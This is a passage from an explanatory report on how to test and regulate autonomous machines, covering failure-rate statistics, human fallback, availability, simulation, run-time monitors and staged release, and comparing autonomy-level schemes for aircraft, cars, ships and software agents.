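Testers must count every dangerous failure, including those that someone caught. If a safety crew takes the helm five times in 30,000 hours and prevents five collisions, the boat has had no accidents but has failed the test. Deciding what to count is hard because nobody knows for certain what would have happened without the crew. California has used a related measure, the rate at which people take over from self-driving cars. Gyagenda and Roth object that a company can lower its rate by choosing easier routes, times of day or weather.

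The formula for *T* depends on three assumptions:

- **The failure rate is constant.** A new boat may have manufacturing faults, and an old one may have worn bearings. Software does not wear out, but it fails when it meets a situation that exposes a mistake, so its failures may come in clusters.
- **The test conditions match those in service.** Suppose fog is present for 5% of a boat's working life, and the boat has one dangerous failure per 1,000 hours in fog and none in clear weather. Its average rate is 5 × 10⁻⁵, five times the limit for a supervisor who catches 90%. It could still pass a 300,000-hour test in clear weather without a single failure.
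- **The software stays the same.** After an update, the tester is strictly measuring a different machine. A fleet of 100 boats with monthly updates collects only about 73,000 hours on each version.

Machines that keep learning while in use continually violate the third assumption. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. The change may be barely noticeable, but it could affect how the vehicle behaves on other brown ground. Test results for such a machine describe only how it behaved when it was tested.

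A less drastic way to handle updates is to keep safety-critical software separate from the rest. The Department of Defense calls this code isolation, and recommends full testing for changes to critical parts and lighter testing for others. A change to the survey boat's map colours would not then require another 300,000 hours of testing. This works only if the parts stay separate, so testers have to check that a fault in the map software cannot slow down or corrupt the steering software.

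### Why the human share needs testing too

A small error in *c*, the fraction of dangerous failures the supervisor catches, matters most when *c* is high. If a supervisor is expected to catch 99% of these failures but catches 98%, the accident rate is twice what was expected, and at 90% it is ten times as high as expected. If the owner has no evidence for the 99% figure, most of the boat's estimated safety is an assumption.

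The FAA describes a similar problem with automatic recovery, in which a backup computer takes over from one that fails. It calls the chance that recovery succeeds "coverage". In its example, two servers each fail once in 30,000 hours on average and take half an hour to repair. With perfect coverage, the pair should run for a billion hours between failures. That falls to 1.5 million hours with 99% coverage and to 300,000 hours with 95%.

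The formula for human fallback gives the same results. Two servers together have a failure every 15,000 hours, and at 99% coverage the system fails to recover from one in a hundred, or one every 1.5 million hours. The FAA concluded that predictions for such systems were of little use because they depended almost entirely on coverage, which nobody could estimate accurately. It advised buyers to spend their money on finding hidden defects in the recovery software instead of on elaborate models. Human fallback differs in many ways from a backup computer, but its calculated failure rate is just as sensitive to the share of failures that are not recovered.

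To measure *c*, a tester can count how many unexpected failures trained supervisors catch. If they miss none, the number of trials needed to show a share of at least *c* with confidence *C* is

*n* = ln(1 − *C*)/ln(*c*)

At 95% confidence, this is 29 trials for a share of 90% and 299 for 99%. The eight successful crews in the earlier small-test example would support a share of only 69%. At 69%, the boat could have no more than about 3.2 dangerous failures per million hours, and its own test would take more than 900,000 hours. A few hundred trials with supervisors can therefore save hundreds of thousands of hours of testing at sea.

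If the tester establishes λ and *c* each at 95% confidence, the combined confidence may be as low as 90%, because either result could be wrong. The trials also need the right mix of failures. Suppose a boat has 100 dangerous failures per million hours. Eighty are engine failures that set off an alarm, and the supervisor catches 99.9% of those. The other 20 are navigation errors with no alarm, and the supervisor catches half. Overall, the supervisor catches about 90%, so the boat has about ten accidents per million hours.

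If engineers then eliminate every engine failure, dangerous failures fall by 80%, but accidents fall by less than 1%. The supervisor catches only half of the remaining failures, so an owner who kept using 90% would calculate two accidents per million hours when the true number is ten. Owners therefore need to measure *c* again after any large change in the kinds of failure, ideally separately for each kind.

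### Availability and the missing crew

Availability concerns every failure that stops the work, whether or not it is dangerous. Let MTBF be the mean time between failures, counted in running hours, and MTTR the mean time to repair, which here includes the time to reach or recover the machine. On average, the machine runs for the MTBF and then stands idle for the MTTR, so the share of time in which it can work is

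MTBF/(MTBF + MTTR)

Suppose a survey boat fails every 500 hours on average. With a crew on board who can repair it in two hours, its availability is 500/502, or 99.6%. Without a crew, someone has to tow it home and repair it there, which takes 48 hours, so its availability falls to 500/548, or 91.2%. In a year of continuous use, the boat is out of action for about a day and a half with a crew and 32 days without one.

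The failure rate is the same in both cases, so removing the crew alone causes the difference. To reach 99.6% without a crew, the boat would have to run for 12,000 hours between failures, 24 times as long as before. The owner might find it cheaper to keep a spare boat, station a repair team nearby, or design the boat so that people ashore can restart its equipment remotely.

The reliability a vessel needs depends on how long it must run without repair, which its autonomy level does not directly determine. A level 5 ferry may carry an engineer, while a level 0 boat operated from shore has nobody on board to repair it. Higher levels affect reliability requirements because they make long trips without people practical. A boat that averages 500 hours between failures has a 98% chance of completing a nine-hour survey without a breakdown, but only a 24% chance of completing a 30-day voyage. Raising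 that 24% to 90% would require an average of more than 6,800 hours between failures.

A cautious machine may be safe but often unavailable. Suppose the uncrewed boat also stops twice in every 500 running hours because of false alarms. If someone ashore can check the camera and restart it within an hour, availability falls only from 91.2% to 90.9%. If each false alarm requires another 48-hour recovery, it falls to 78%. The owner may then make the alarms less sensitive, which could increase the accident rate. A specification should therefore set both an accident rate and an availability, so that a supplier cannot improve one by worsening the other.

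The same availability figure can also describe very different patterns of failure. A boat that fails every five hours and recovers in just over a minute has the same 99.6% availability as one that fails every 500 hours and takes two hours to repair. Losing steering for a minute every five hours would be a nuisance in open water but dangerous in a harbour. The FAA lists difficulties with availability as a contract requirement among its reasons for changing its approach. A buyer can avoid this ambiguity by specifying the time between failures and the repair time separately.

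### What simulation can replace

Few manufacturers can afford 3 million hours at sea, so they need other evidence. The Department of Defense believes that no single test method provides enough. Methods that cover many situations have to simplify them, while realistic trials are slow, expensive and limited to a few situations. The department recommends combining the results in an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim about a system to evidence and records possible objections.

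Simulation provides the most test hours for the least money. A hundred computers that each run a simulated boat at 100 times normal speed would complete 3 million hours in less than two weeks. They could also try situations that would be too dangerous at sea. Running many simulations matters because weather, terrain, traffic and enemy action can easily combine into billions or trillions of situations, according to a Department of Defense estimate.

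But simulated hours are useful only to the extent that the simulation resembles the sea. If the simulated radar never mistakes a wave for a boat, no amount of simulated testing can show what the software does when the real radar does. Running the simulation faster than real time can also cause errors, because some decision software works properly only in real time. The Department of Defense therefore treats simulation as a complement to live testing, not a replacement.

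Its guidebook describes a cycle that uses simulation and physical testing to improve each other. Testers first run a large number of quick simulations to find where the software begins to struggle. They then use real equipment to test the situations where the outcome is in doubt, skipping those where the software is certain to succeed or fail because they would learn little from them. If the physical results differ from the simulated ones, the simulation usually contains a mistaken assumption, so the testers correct it and repeat the earlier runs. They then widen the test from single components, such as a camera and its detection software, to the whole machine.

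A failure in simulation is often more informative than a success. If the real navigation software steers a simulated boat into a simulated ferry, engineers can examine the decision and usually find out whether the same thing could happen at sea. A million successful simulated trips may only mean that the simulation was too easy. Simulation can therefore replace much of the sea time needed to find faults, but little of the sea time needed to show that dangerous failures are rare.

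Some testers use Bayesian statistics, which combine earlier evidence with new results, to count simulation towards part of the required testing. For example, they might treat a thorough programme of simulations as equivalent to 100,000 failure-free hours at sea. A boat whose supervisor catches 90% of failures would then need 200,000 more hours instead of 300,000. The saving depends on the 100,000 figure, which the testers would have to justify by comparing earlier simulations with results at sea.

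### What scenario tests can replace

Scenario tests save time by creating dangerous situations on purpose. Suppose an autonomous boat meets a crossing ferry once every 100 hours in normal service, and its owner can accept one dangerous mistake in 1,000 meetings. To show this at 95% confidence, the boat must handle about 3,000 meetings without a mistake. That would take about 300,000 hours in normal service, but a test team that stages four meetings an hour could finish in about 750 hours.

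The saving applies only to ferries, because the tests would not show how the boat reacts to a swimmer or a drifting fishing net. The staged meetings also have to resemble real ones in speed, angle, visibility and the behaviour of the other captain. Repeating one easy meeting 3,000 times would satisfy the formula but prove almost nothing. Testers can spread their tests over many combinations by using design of experiments, a statistical method for choosing the combinations that provide the most information.

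Testers can also look for the limits of what the machine can handle, or have an opposing team try to defeat it. These tests are good at finding weaknesses, but they do not measure the failure rate in normal service. Because the testers choose the hardest cases, a boat that fails 10% of the tests may rarely fail at sea. The tests can also miss situations that nobody thought of, so passing them all does not guarantee that the boat won't fail.

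Some tests can use simulated danger. In live, virtual and constructive testing, as the US military calls it, an exercise can combine real equipment with people in simulators and vessels that exist only in software. The survey boat could cross an empty bay while its computer receives signals from a simulated ferry. A tester could run the 299 trials with supervisors the same way, without endangering anyone. Those trials would still leave some doubt, because supervisors may be more alert during a test than at three in the morning on an ordinary shift.

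Test scenarios depend heavily on the autonomy level. Livermore and Leonard explain that Air Force testers traditionally assumed a trained pilot and tested only the aircraft. When software makes a pilot's decisions, testers must also examine those decisions. Livermore and Leonard suggest an approach similar to pilot training, in which testers check that the software can do one task after another.

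One machine may switch between needing approval for each decision, working under a person who can intervene, and running without oversight. The Department of Defense advises testers to examine each mode, the changes between modes, and what happens when a person ought to intervene but does not. For a level 3 boat, that means leaving the supervisor's desk empty during some tests. Tests of a level 4 boat also need to have the boat and the operator try to take control at the same time.

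### What a run-time monitor can replace

A run-time monitor is a separate, usually simpler, program that checks the machine's behavior during operation and takes over if the machine is about to do something unsafe. On the survey boat, it might compare the planned course with a chart of shallow water and stop the boat if the main software is about to steer it into the shallows. The monitor does not need to be able to plan a survey.

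Alves and colleagues illustrate the difference with landing gear. Software that flies an aircraft may need complicated rules for when to raise the gear, but a monitor could simply require the gear to be up above 5,000 feet or 250 knots, except in an emergency. Engineers can check a short rule like this far more thoroughly than a neural network, and may be able to prove mathematically that the monitor follows it, though not that the rule itself is right.

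In the formula, a monitor plays the same part as a person. If it catches a share *m* of dangerous failures, and a person catches a share *c* of the rest, the accident rate is

λ(1 − *m*)(1 − *c*)

A level 5 boat has no human fallback, but a monitor that catches 99% of dangerous failures would allow the main software to fail dangerously once every 10,000 hours instead of once every million. Testing the main software would then take 30,000 hours instead of 3 million. The Department of Defense also accepts that certification can rely on weaker evidence about the rest of the software when a validated monitor is on board.

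This moves part of the burden to the monitor, which needs its own tests. Engineers can insert thousands of artificial faults in simulation and count how many the monitor catches, but they can insert only faults they have thought of. For example, a month after Cassini launched, a pressure regulator leaked so badly that engineers had to redesign the spacecraft's carefully planned fault protection.

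The monitor must also be independent. If 5% of dangerous failures come from a faulty position signal that the monitor also uses, the monitor can catch at most 95% of dangerous failures. The main software would then have to fail dangerously no more than once every 50,000 hours, even if the monitor caught every other failure. The monitor also needs a safe action to take, and stopping is not always safe.

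Despite these limits, a monitor can replace more test hours than simulation can, because it can prevent accidents directly, while simulation only improves what engineers know about the boat. For example, a monitor can stop the boat before it hits a sandbank even if nobody ever finds out why the main software chose that course.

### What staged release can replace

In a staged release, the machine starts with a few tasks in easy conditions and takes on more as evidence accumulates. The Department of Defense calls one form of this "task-based certification" and compares it to how people earn qualifications during training. The survey boat might first work by day in one bay with a safety crew on board, then with a supervisor ashore, and later at night or in heavier traffic.

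The owner could start with a 30,000-hour test, which is enough for a boat whose safety crew catches 99% of dangerous failures. Fifty boats would then enter service with crews and run 6,000 hours each in a year, a total of 300,000 hours. If there are no dangerous failures, even ones the crews catch, the owner has enough evidence to replace the crews with supervisors who catch 90%. Removing human fallback completely would take 3 million hours, or ten years with the same fleet.

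The fleet does useful work during this time, so its hours cost much less than those of a test programme, and they come from real traffic and weather. But the software has to stay the same for the whole year, or the owner has to show that the changes could not affect safety. The crews must report every intervention honestly, even though a single report could delay the next stage. If the owner later moves the boats to a busier port, the hours from the quiet bay are only partly relevant.

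Other people on the water bear some of the risk. At the accepted rate of one accident per million hours, a fleet that runs for 300,000 hours has about a 26% chance of at least one accident. Staged release therefore cannot replace the first test, which must show that the machine and its crew are safe enough to begin.

The Department of Defense recommends plotting major failures, minor failures, losses of control and wrong decisions over time, and using the trend to predict when a system will be good enough. An improving trend is not enough to justify moving to the next stage, because the predicted rate has yet to be confirmed. Suppose the fleet has 12 dangerous failures in its first 10,000 hours, 6 in the next 10,000 and 3 in the 10,000 after that. If the number kept halving every 10,000 hours, the rate would reach one per million hours after roughly 80,000 more hours, but confirming that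 rate would take 3 million hours without a failure.

The prediction helps a manager decide whether the project is on schedule, but it is weak evidence of safety. Engineers tend to fix the common faults first, so the remaining ones may be rarer and harder to find. According to the guidebook, most of the models behind these predictions also leave out changes in the environment.

Testing has to continue after the last stage, because many of the worst failures are too rare to appear beforehand. The owner can record what every boat does and go back to an earlier stage if near misses become more frequent. To keep that option, the owner must still be able to staff the boats, which may not be possible if it has dismissed its crews and closed its supervisors' desks.

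## Standards and rules that tie requirements to a level

Deriving a failure rate or a number of test hours from a level takes engineering reasoning. Regulators in aviation, road transport and shipping have linked a manufacturer's obligations more directly to how a machine shares control with people, and researchers have proposed a similar link for software agents. Some of these texts are binding, while others are drafts or voluntary guidance. Their scales also measure different things, so a "Level 3" aircraft system has little in common with a Level 3 car or ship.

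### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ranks aircraft and air traffic systems by authority, which it defines as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. It set out six levels in March 2024, in the second issue of a non-binding concept paper. The ranking covers only systems that contain machine learning, software that derives its behaviour from data instead of hand-written rules. A conventional autopilot therefore has no EASA level, although it is at level 2 on the six-level scale.

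Suppose an airliner's destination closes during the flight and someone has to choose another airport. The second column below applies EASA's definitions to this invented case. The last column lists what EASA expects a designer to add for the people who use the system.

| EASA level | When the destination closes | Authority of the user | What the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A. Human augmentation | The system predicts the weather at nearby airports | Full | Nothing beyond existing rules for cockpit displays |
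| 1B. Human assistance | It ranks the airports, and the pilot picks one | Full | Explanations that let the pilot judge the advice |
| 2A. Human-AI cooperation | It sets up the approach to the chosen airport, and the pilot can check and stop every step | Full | Feedback on each decision or action, and a fixed division of tasks |
| 2B. Human-AI collaboration | It discusses the options with the pilot, and the two share out the work as they go | Partial | A shared picture of the situation, and the ability to negotiate and reassign tasks |
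| 3A. Safeguarded advanced automation | The aircraft diverts by itself, and a person on the ground can override it after an alert | Limited | Enough information for that person to override it in time |
| 3B. Non-supervised advanced automation | The aircraft diverts with nobody overseeing it | None | No explanations for a user, because there is no user |

At Level 1B, an explanation might include the system's goal, the data it used and the trade-offs it made, such as between fuel use and delay. EASA recognises that more detail is not always better. An experienced pilot needs less than a novice, and in an emergency a pilot may not have time to read a long explanation, so a designer can postpone it until after the action.

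The requirements change most between Levels 2A and 2B. A 2B system should detect when a busy pilot has settled on a poor plan, propose a better one with reasons, and act on a refusal. In a time-critical situation, it should detect a bad decision and alert the pilot early enough to help. EASA expects to certify Levels 1A to 2A without changing existing regulations, but anticipates new guidance and possibly changed specifications for 2B.

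The boundary between 1B and 2A is less clear than it appears in the table. EASA places automatic execution of a pilot's decision at 2A, but a note on Level 1 allows some automatic execution there too. If a system suggests an airport and loads the route once the pilot accepts, its manufacturer could argue for either level. EASA tells manufacturers to assume the higher level when in doubt. A system that works at several levels is classified at the highest of them for the whole flight, even when the pilot is using only its simplest functions.

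The AI level and the assurance level together determine how much evidence EASA requires. The assurance level reflects how much harm a failure could cause and sets how rigorous the development must be. The two levels are largely independent. For example, a 1A system that only displays information can be safety-critical if pilots rely on the display to land. EASA specifies which AI levels and assurance levels each of its objectives applies to. For now, it will not accept machine learning in aircraft components that need either of the two highest assurance levels.

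None of these rules sets a number of failure-free hours that a manufacturer must complete. In conventional aviation safety assessments, engineers calculate the probability of random failure for hardware but assign no failure rate λ to software. They rely instead on a disciplined development process to keep software design errors rare. For machine learning, EASA also calls for evidence about the training data, limits on how much worse the model may perform on unseen data, and monitoring that detects inputs outside the operating conditions.

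EASA has begun turning these objectives into rules. It made its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which EASA wrote in response to the European Union's AI Act. It covers Levels 1 and 2 and excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic, according to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on the drone website 120mAGL. A second proposal is meant to connect the specifications to existing aviation law.

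In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says the proposal classifies systems by their authority, with safety impact as an additional criterion. The proposal also bars safety-related systems from learning while in service, so any update has to go through a documented change process.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to the idea behind the upper levels. It told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers, and warned against rules that could be interpreted as giving an AI system even limited authority. By that standard, a regulator should not define Level 2B, because a definition with approval criteria encourages manufacturers to apply. EASA could reply that manufacturers will propose such systems anyway and that a definition makes the extra duties explicit. But the association is right that a level written to describe a system can come to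 be treated as permission for it.

EASA (2026) opened a draft third issue of the concept paper for comments until 12 August 2026. The draft extends the guidance to Level 3. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft, describes two substitutes for a pilot who watches continuously. In remote oversight, a person steps in only after an alert, while in delegated oversight, a separate machine emulates the watching human. That machine resembles a run-time monitor and needs the same independence.

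### Cars

SAE's driving levels rest on three questions: who controls steering and speed, who watches the road, and who is the fallback.

| SAE level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1. Driver assistance | The system controls one, the driver the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2. Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver |
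| 3. Conditional driving automation | System | System | A user who must respond to a request to take over |
| 4. High driving automation | System | System | System |
| 5. Full driving automation | System, wherever a person could reasonably drive | System | System |

The levels come from SAE J3016. Its April 2021 edition is a recommended practice, which has legal force only where a law or contract adopts it. SAE describes the document as a classification that sets no requirements for a system and implies no judgement of the system's performance.

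Under SAE's definitions, a system's level depends on what its manufacturer designed it to do. A prototype robotaxi with a safety driver at the wheel is still Level 4 if its maker intends to sell it as a car that needs no driver. SAE explicitly says that supervision during testing does not make it Level 2. Frequent crashes would not change its level either, so the level is not evidence that the car is ready for the road.

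Tests come mainly from United Nations vehicle regulations. Under a 1958 agreement, countries that apply one of these regulations must accept each other's approvals under it. The United States is not a party to the agreement and lets manufacturers certify their own cars. The UN regulations cover particular functions, and different ones apply as the driver's duties shrink.

**Driver assistance.** Since 2017, Regulation 79, on steering, has covered systems that keep a car in its lane. If the driver lets go of the wheel, the car must show a warning within 15 seconds, add a sound if the driver still does not respond, and eventually switch the function off. Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers systems that control steering and speed together, which is roughly SAE Level 2. The car must monitor the driver's attention and escalate its warnings if the driver stops paying attention.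 Because the driver remains responsible throughout, many of the requirements are meant to keep the driver involved.

Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers automated lane keeping at SAE Level 3, in which the system drives in a motorway lane while the driver does something else. The first version applied up to 60 kilometres an hour, and an amendment later raised the limit to 130. The system must check that the driver is in the seat and able to respond. If the driver needs to take over, the system issues a request and keeps driving. It waits at least ten seconds and, if the driver has still not taken over, begins a manoeuvre to bring the car to a safe stop.

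Since nobody has to watch the road, Regulation 157 also sets minimum driving performance. One requirement concerns a slower car that cuts in. In the original text, the system had to avoid a collision if the time to collision, in seconds, was more than

*v*/(2 × 6) + 0.35

where *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first term is the time needed if the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and the second allows 0.35 seconds before the brakes act. Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 kilometres an hour and the other car at 30. The difference is 8.3 metres per second, so the limit is 1.04 seconds, or a gap of about 8.7 metres. The system has to cope with any larger gap, provided that the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

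This requirement is more concrete than anything in J3016, and testers can check it on a track in an afternoon. But it covers only one danger, so a system could pass every such test and still mistake a lorry for a bridge.

That limitation becomes more serious for cars in cities, where a regulator cannot list every danger. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted a regulation for automated driving systems that relies instead on a safety case. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes it as the first international regulation for driverless systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle rules, the draft is numbered 185 and applies to passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers.

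At the same session, the forum voted on a parallel text for countries outside the 1958 agreement, such as the United States. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the main duties the text sets for manufacturers. They must run a safety management system, test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and document a safety case that the vehicle can perform the whole driving task safely. They must also monitor the vehicles after they go on sale and report what they find.

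*The UN GTR for ADS*, an account of both texts by the security company AUTOCRYPT, notes that they also cover vehicles with no user to fall back on. A Level 3 car and a Level 4 taxi can therefore come under the same regulation. In the safety case, the car's manufacturer must show that a user will respond in time or that the car copes if not, while the taxi's manufacturer must show that the taxi copes in every case.

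The new regulation was not yet binding in early December 2026. The 1958 agreement gives governments six months to object after they receive notice of a regulation, so this one could not take effect before late December. A Council of the EU document also lists amendments to the older Regulations 79, 157 and 171 among the proposals for the June session, so a manufacturer needs to check which version applies on the date of approval.

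### Ships

Classification societies are private organisations that inspect ships against their own technical rules. Shipowners follow these rules because insurers and governments rely on the societies' certificates. Lloyd's Register, based in London, published guidance in 2016 with seven autonomy levels, which maritime writers still quote widely:

- AL 0: people do everything by hand.
- AL 1 and 2: the ship's systems give advice, at level 2 also from ashore.
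- AL 3: the ship acts with a person "in the loop", who approves its decisions.
- AL 4: it acts with a person "on the loop", who can step in.
- AL 5 and 6: it acts by itself, with rare supervision at level 5 and none at level 6.

DNV, a Norwegian classification society, has more recently rated functions such as navigation and engineering separately, so a ship can have a fully autonomous engine room and a remotely controlled bridge. Its classes are remote control, decision support, supervised autonomy and full autonomy.

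The UK's industry code for autonomous ships has six "levels of control". Maritime UK, an industry body, first published the code in 2017 and has revised it several times. It is voluntary. On the survey boat, the levels would work as follows:

- **0, manned.** The crew is on board and in control.
- **1, operated.** A person ashore makes every decision and steers by radio or cable.
- **2, directed.** The boat may suggest going round a ferry, but waits for permission.
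- **3, delegated.** The boat announces that it will go round the ferry, and does so unless the operator objects in time.
- **4, monitored.** The boat goes round the ferry and reports it. The operator may watch.
- **5, autonomous.** The boat goes round the ferry without having to tell anyone.

At level 1 the boat does no more by itself than at level 0, but the helmsman steers it remotely, so it needs a radio link, cameras and a plan for losing both. The step from level 2 to level 3 replaces management by consent with management by exception.

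British law uses a coarser division than the industry scale. The third edition of the government's Workboat Code, which took effect in December 2023, has an annex for small, remotely operated vessels with nobody on board. Where the code applies, a boat needs certification under it whatever its level on the industry scale.

The main international text is a code from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* describes the code as goal-based, meaning that it sets the required result and designers choose how to achieve it. Its central goal is for remotely controlled and autonomous ships to be as safe as conventional ones. The code applies to cargo ships and took effect on 1 July 2026, but governments do not have to apply it. Lloyd's Register expects a mandatory version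 to be in force on 1 January 2032, after a period for governments and shipowners to gain experience.

IMO had earlier sorted ships into four degrees of autonomy to find out which of its treaties would need changes. The code uses a simpler distinction and covers ships that are remotely operated or autonomous, even with crew on board, according to *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, the NUS Centre for International Law's analysis of an advanced draft. The draft defines an autonomous ship as one whose systems are "designed and proved" to work without human assistance or interaction.

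The word "proved" sets this definition apart from SAE's. A car can be classed as Level 4 on its design intention alone, but under the draft a ship would count as autonomous only if its owner had evidence that it could manage without people. An IMO working group also agreed in 2023 that every autonomous ship, whatever its degree of autonomy, should have a human master, who need not be on board. Responsibility therefore does not pass to the machine, even when the machine controls the ship.

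### Software agents

A software agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks by using tools such as a web browser or a company's database. The five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) depend on the role that is left for the user. Take an agent that handles refund requests for an online shop:

1. As an **operator**, an employee decides each case and asks the agent for help, such as drafting a reply.
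2. As a **collaborator**, the employee works on cases alongside the agent, and either may pick up the other's unfinished work.
3. As a **consultant**, the employee answers the agent's questions about preferences or policy, while the agent takes the lead.
4. As an **approver**, the employee hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something risky, such as refunding more than £500.
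5. As an **observer**, the employee can read a log and stop the agent, but does not take part.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats the level as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability and its surroundings, while NIST's framework treats it as an index of capability. The same program can therefore have very different levels under the two. For example, a shop might run the most capable agent available at level 1 because its refunds carry legal risk, or run a poor one at level 5 without having considered what level is appropriate.

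Moving up a level mostly changes how the user can intervene. At level 2, the employee needs to see and edit the agent's work in progress. At level 4, the agent must reliably recognise a risky action before taking it, because the employee will see only the actions it flags as risky. At level 5, the shop needs a stop button that works while several hundred refunds are under way.

The paper proposes *autonomy certificates* to control these moves. A developer would submit evidence about what the agent can do and where it will work, and an outside body would certify the highest level at which the agent may run. One way to find that level is to test how little user help the agent needs to reach a required accuracy. If the required accuracy is 98%, and the refund agent decides 99% of cases correctly with an approver but only 90% alone, its certificate would stop at level 4.

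A certificate of this kind would help a second agent, or its owner, decide whether to hand over work. It would be hard to keep accurate, because developers often replace the underlying models and a new tool can suddenly change what an agent can do. Users can also change the level. An employee who approves every request without reading it turns a level 4 agent into a level 5 one, and the certificate would not show the change.

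Certificates are a research proposal, and other groups suggest different uses for autonomy levels. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, argues that controls on agents should increase with their autonomy, as they do for cars and drones. The European think tank interface suggests classifying agents by autonomy as a first step towards deciding who is liable for their mistakes.

Governments have so far preferred to treat autonomy as one risk factor among several. Singapore's voluntary framework for AI agents, published in January 2026, also includes factors such as access to sensitive data and whether an action can be undone. Under this approach, the refund agent might need fewer safeguards at level 5 than a level 3 agent that can delete customer records.

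### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | Legal force | What it ranks | Fallback | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's AI levels | Guidance (2024); proposed rules (2025) | Authority to decide | The user up to 2B; the machine with a person on call at 3A; the machine at 3B | Safety assessment, plus evidence about data, model and users |
| SAE J3016 | Voluntary (2021) | Division of the driving task | The driver up to Level 2; a user on request at Level 3; the system above that | None |
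| UN Regulations 79, 171 and 157 | Binding where countries apply them | Nothing; each covers certain functions | The driver; under 157, also the car if the driver does not respond | Fixed tests and audits |
| UN regulation on automated driving | Adopted June 2026 | Nothing; it covers systems that do all the driving | A user or the system | Safety case, three kinds of test, monitoring in service |
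| UK industry code for ships | Voluntary | Who makes and permits decisions | The operator at lower levels, increasingly the vessel | Risk assessment |
| IMO's code for ships | Voluntary (July 2026) | Nothing; it separates remote from autonomous operation | Remote operators, crew or the ship | Proof of safety equal to a conventional ship's |
| Agent levels | Research proposal (2025) | The user's role | The user up to level 4; the agent at level 5 | Evidence for a certificate |

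The next table compares four of these scales with the six-level scale. The matches are an interpretation and assume that each machine can do the range of work the six-level definitions require.

| Six-level scale | SAE | EASA | UK ship code | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Human-operated | 0 | 1A, 1B | 0, 1 | none |
| 1. Human-assisted | 0 | none | none | none |
| 2. Human-delegated | 1, 2 | 2A | none | 1 |
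| 3. Human-supervised | 3, loosely | 3A, loosely | 2, 3 | 3, 4 |
| 4. Mixed-initiative | none | 2B | none | 2 |
| 5. Fully autonomous | 4, 5 | 3B | 4, 5 | 5 |

Only the SAE and UK columns stay in order from top to bottom. EASA and the agent scale both put shared control below supervision. EASA places a virtual co-pilot that negotiates with the pilot at 2B, below a drone that flies alone until an alert brings in its operator, at 3A. The six-level scale puts these two in the opposite order. A converter that simply matched ranks would get both the order and the numbers of these systems wrong.

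SAE Level 3 also fits the six-level scale badly because its driver may stop monitoring the machine and only has to respond when asked. A human supervisor has to keep monitoring, and the scale has no rank for someone who doesn't monitor but must be available to respond. The same problem arises with EASA's 3A and with the remote staff of a driverless taxi company.

The UK code divides supervision more finely than the six-level scale because it gives consent and veto separate levels. It has no level for a boat's autopilot that holds a course until someone switches it off. Such an autopilot acts without permission for each action, but it neither proposes plans nor announces them.

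### Whether the level or the risk triggers the duty

Some requirements depend on a system's level, and others on the risk posed by its failure. Suppose a manufacturer upgrades a weather display from showing forecasts (1A) to recommending a route (1B), and a failure would do equal harm in both versions. EASA's guidance then calls for explanations that the first version did not need, because the level has changed. If the manufacturer instead leaves the display at 1A but sells it for a use in which an error could cause a crash, the added risk raises the assurance level, and the development process has to become stricter.

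Some EASA duties depend on the level because the risk comes from how the user relates to the system. EASA's slide set *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence* includes an objective for Level 2 systems to avoid any risk of creating attachment or manipulating the user's behaviour. A pilot might grow attached to a co-pilot that talks, but is unlikely to grow attached to a weather forecast.

The driver's role determines which UN vehicle regulation applies, and the SAE level has no effect of its own. If a manufacturer tells drivers that they may read a book on the motorway, the system has to meet the requirements for automated driving, even if its software is identical to last year's driver assistance system. Under the newest regulation, the manufacturer then has to present an argument about the system's risk. IMO's code similarly applies to ships because they are remotely operated or autonomous,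 and it aims for the same level of safety however the crew and the machine divide the work.

Under EASA's approach, a manufacturer states a level and then learns what evidence to supply. With agent certificates, the developer would instead supply evidence first, which would determine the level the agent may run at. This order helps when designers can change the level with a setting, because a level stated in advance would give a regulator little information about how customers will later run the agent.

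Duties that depend on the level are easier to check in advance than duties that depend on risk. An inspector can tell from the manual whether the driver must watch the road, but needs engineers and data to judge whether a risk is acceptable. However, a manufacturer can choose the level. By labeling its car as driver assistance, it avoids the requirements for cars that monitor the road themselves, even though a driver who rarely has to intervene may stop watching. The lower level could then be more dangerous, because the rules for it assume a driver who is ready to take over.

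EASA's instruction to assume the higher level in doubtful cases reduces this incentive, and Regulation 171's driver monitoring addresses it more directly. A regulator could go further and require manufacturers of lower-level systems to measure how often real drivers catch a failure. If drivers caught a smaller share of failures than the figure used in the safety assessment, the manufacturer would have to improve the driver monitoring or meet the requirements for a system without a human fallback. None of the texts compared here sets such a threshold.

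## The rule that a composite system takes its lowest component's level

Most machines combine parts that need different amounts of human input. A survey boat may record its sonar data without anyone's help and still need a person with a joystick to get out of the harbour. An owner who wants to put a single level in a contract therefore needs a way to combine the levels of the parts. The lowest-level rule gives the whole system the level of its lowest-ranked component:

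L(system) = min L(component)

Here L is the autonomy level and min means the smallest value, so a system with parts at levels 5, 3 and 2 is at level 2.

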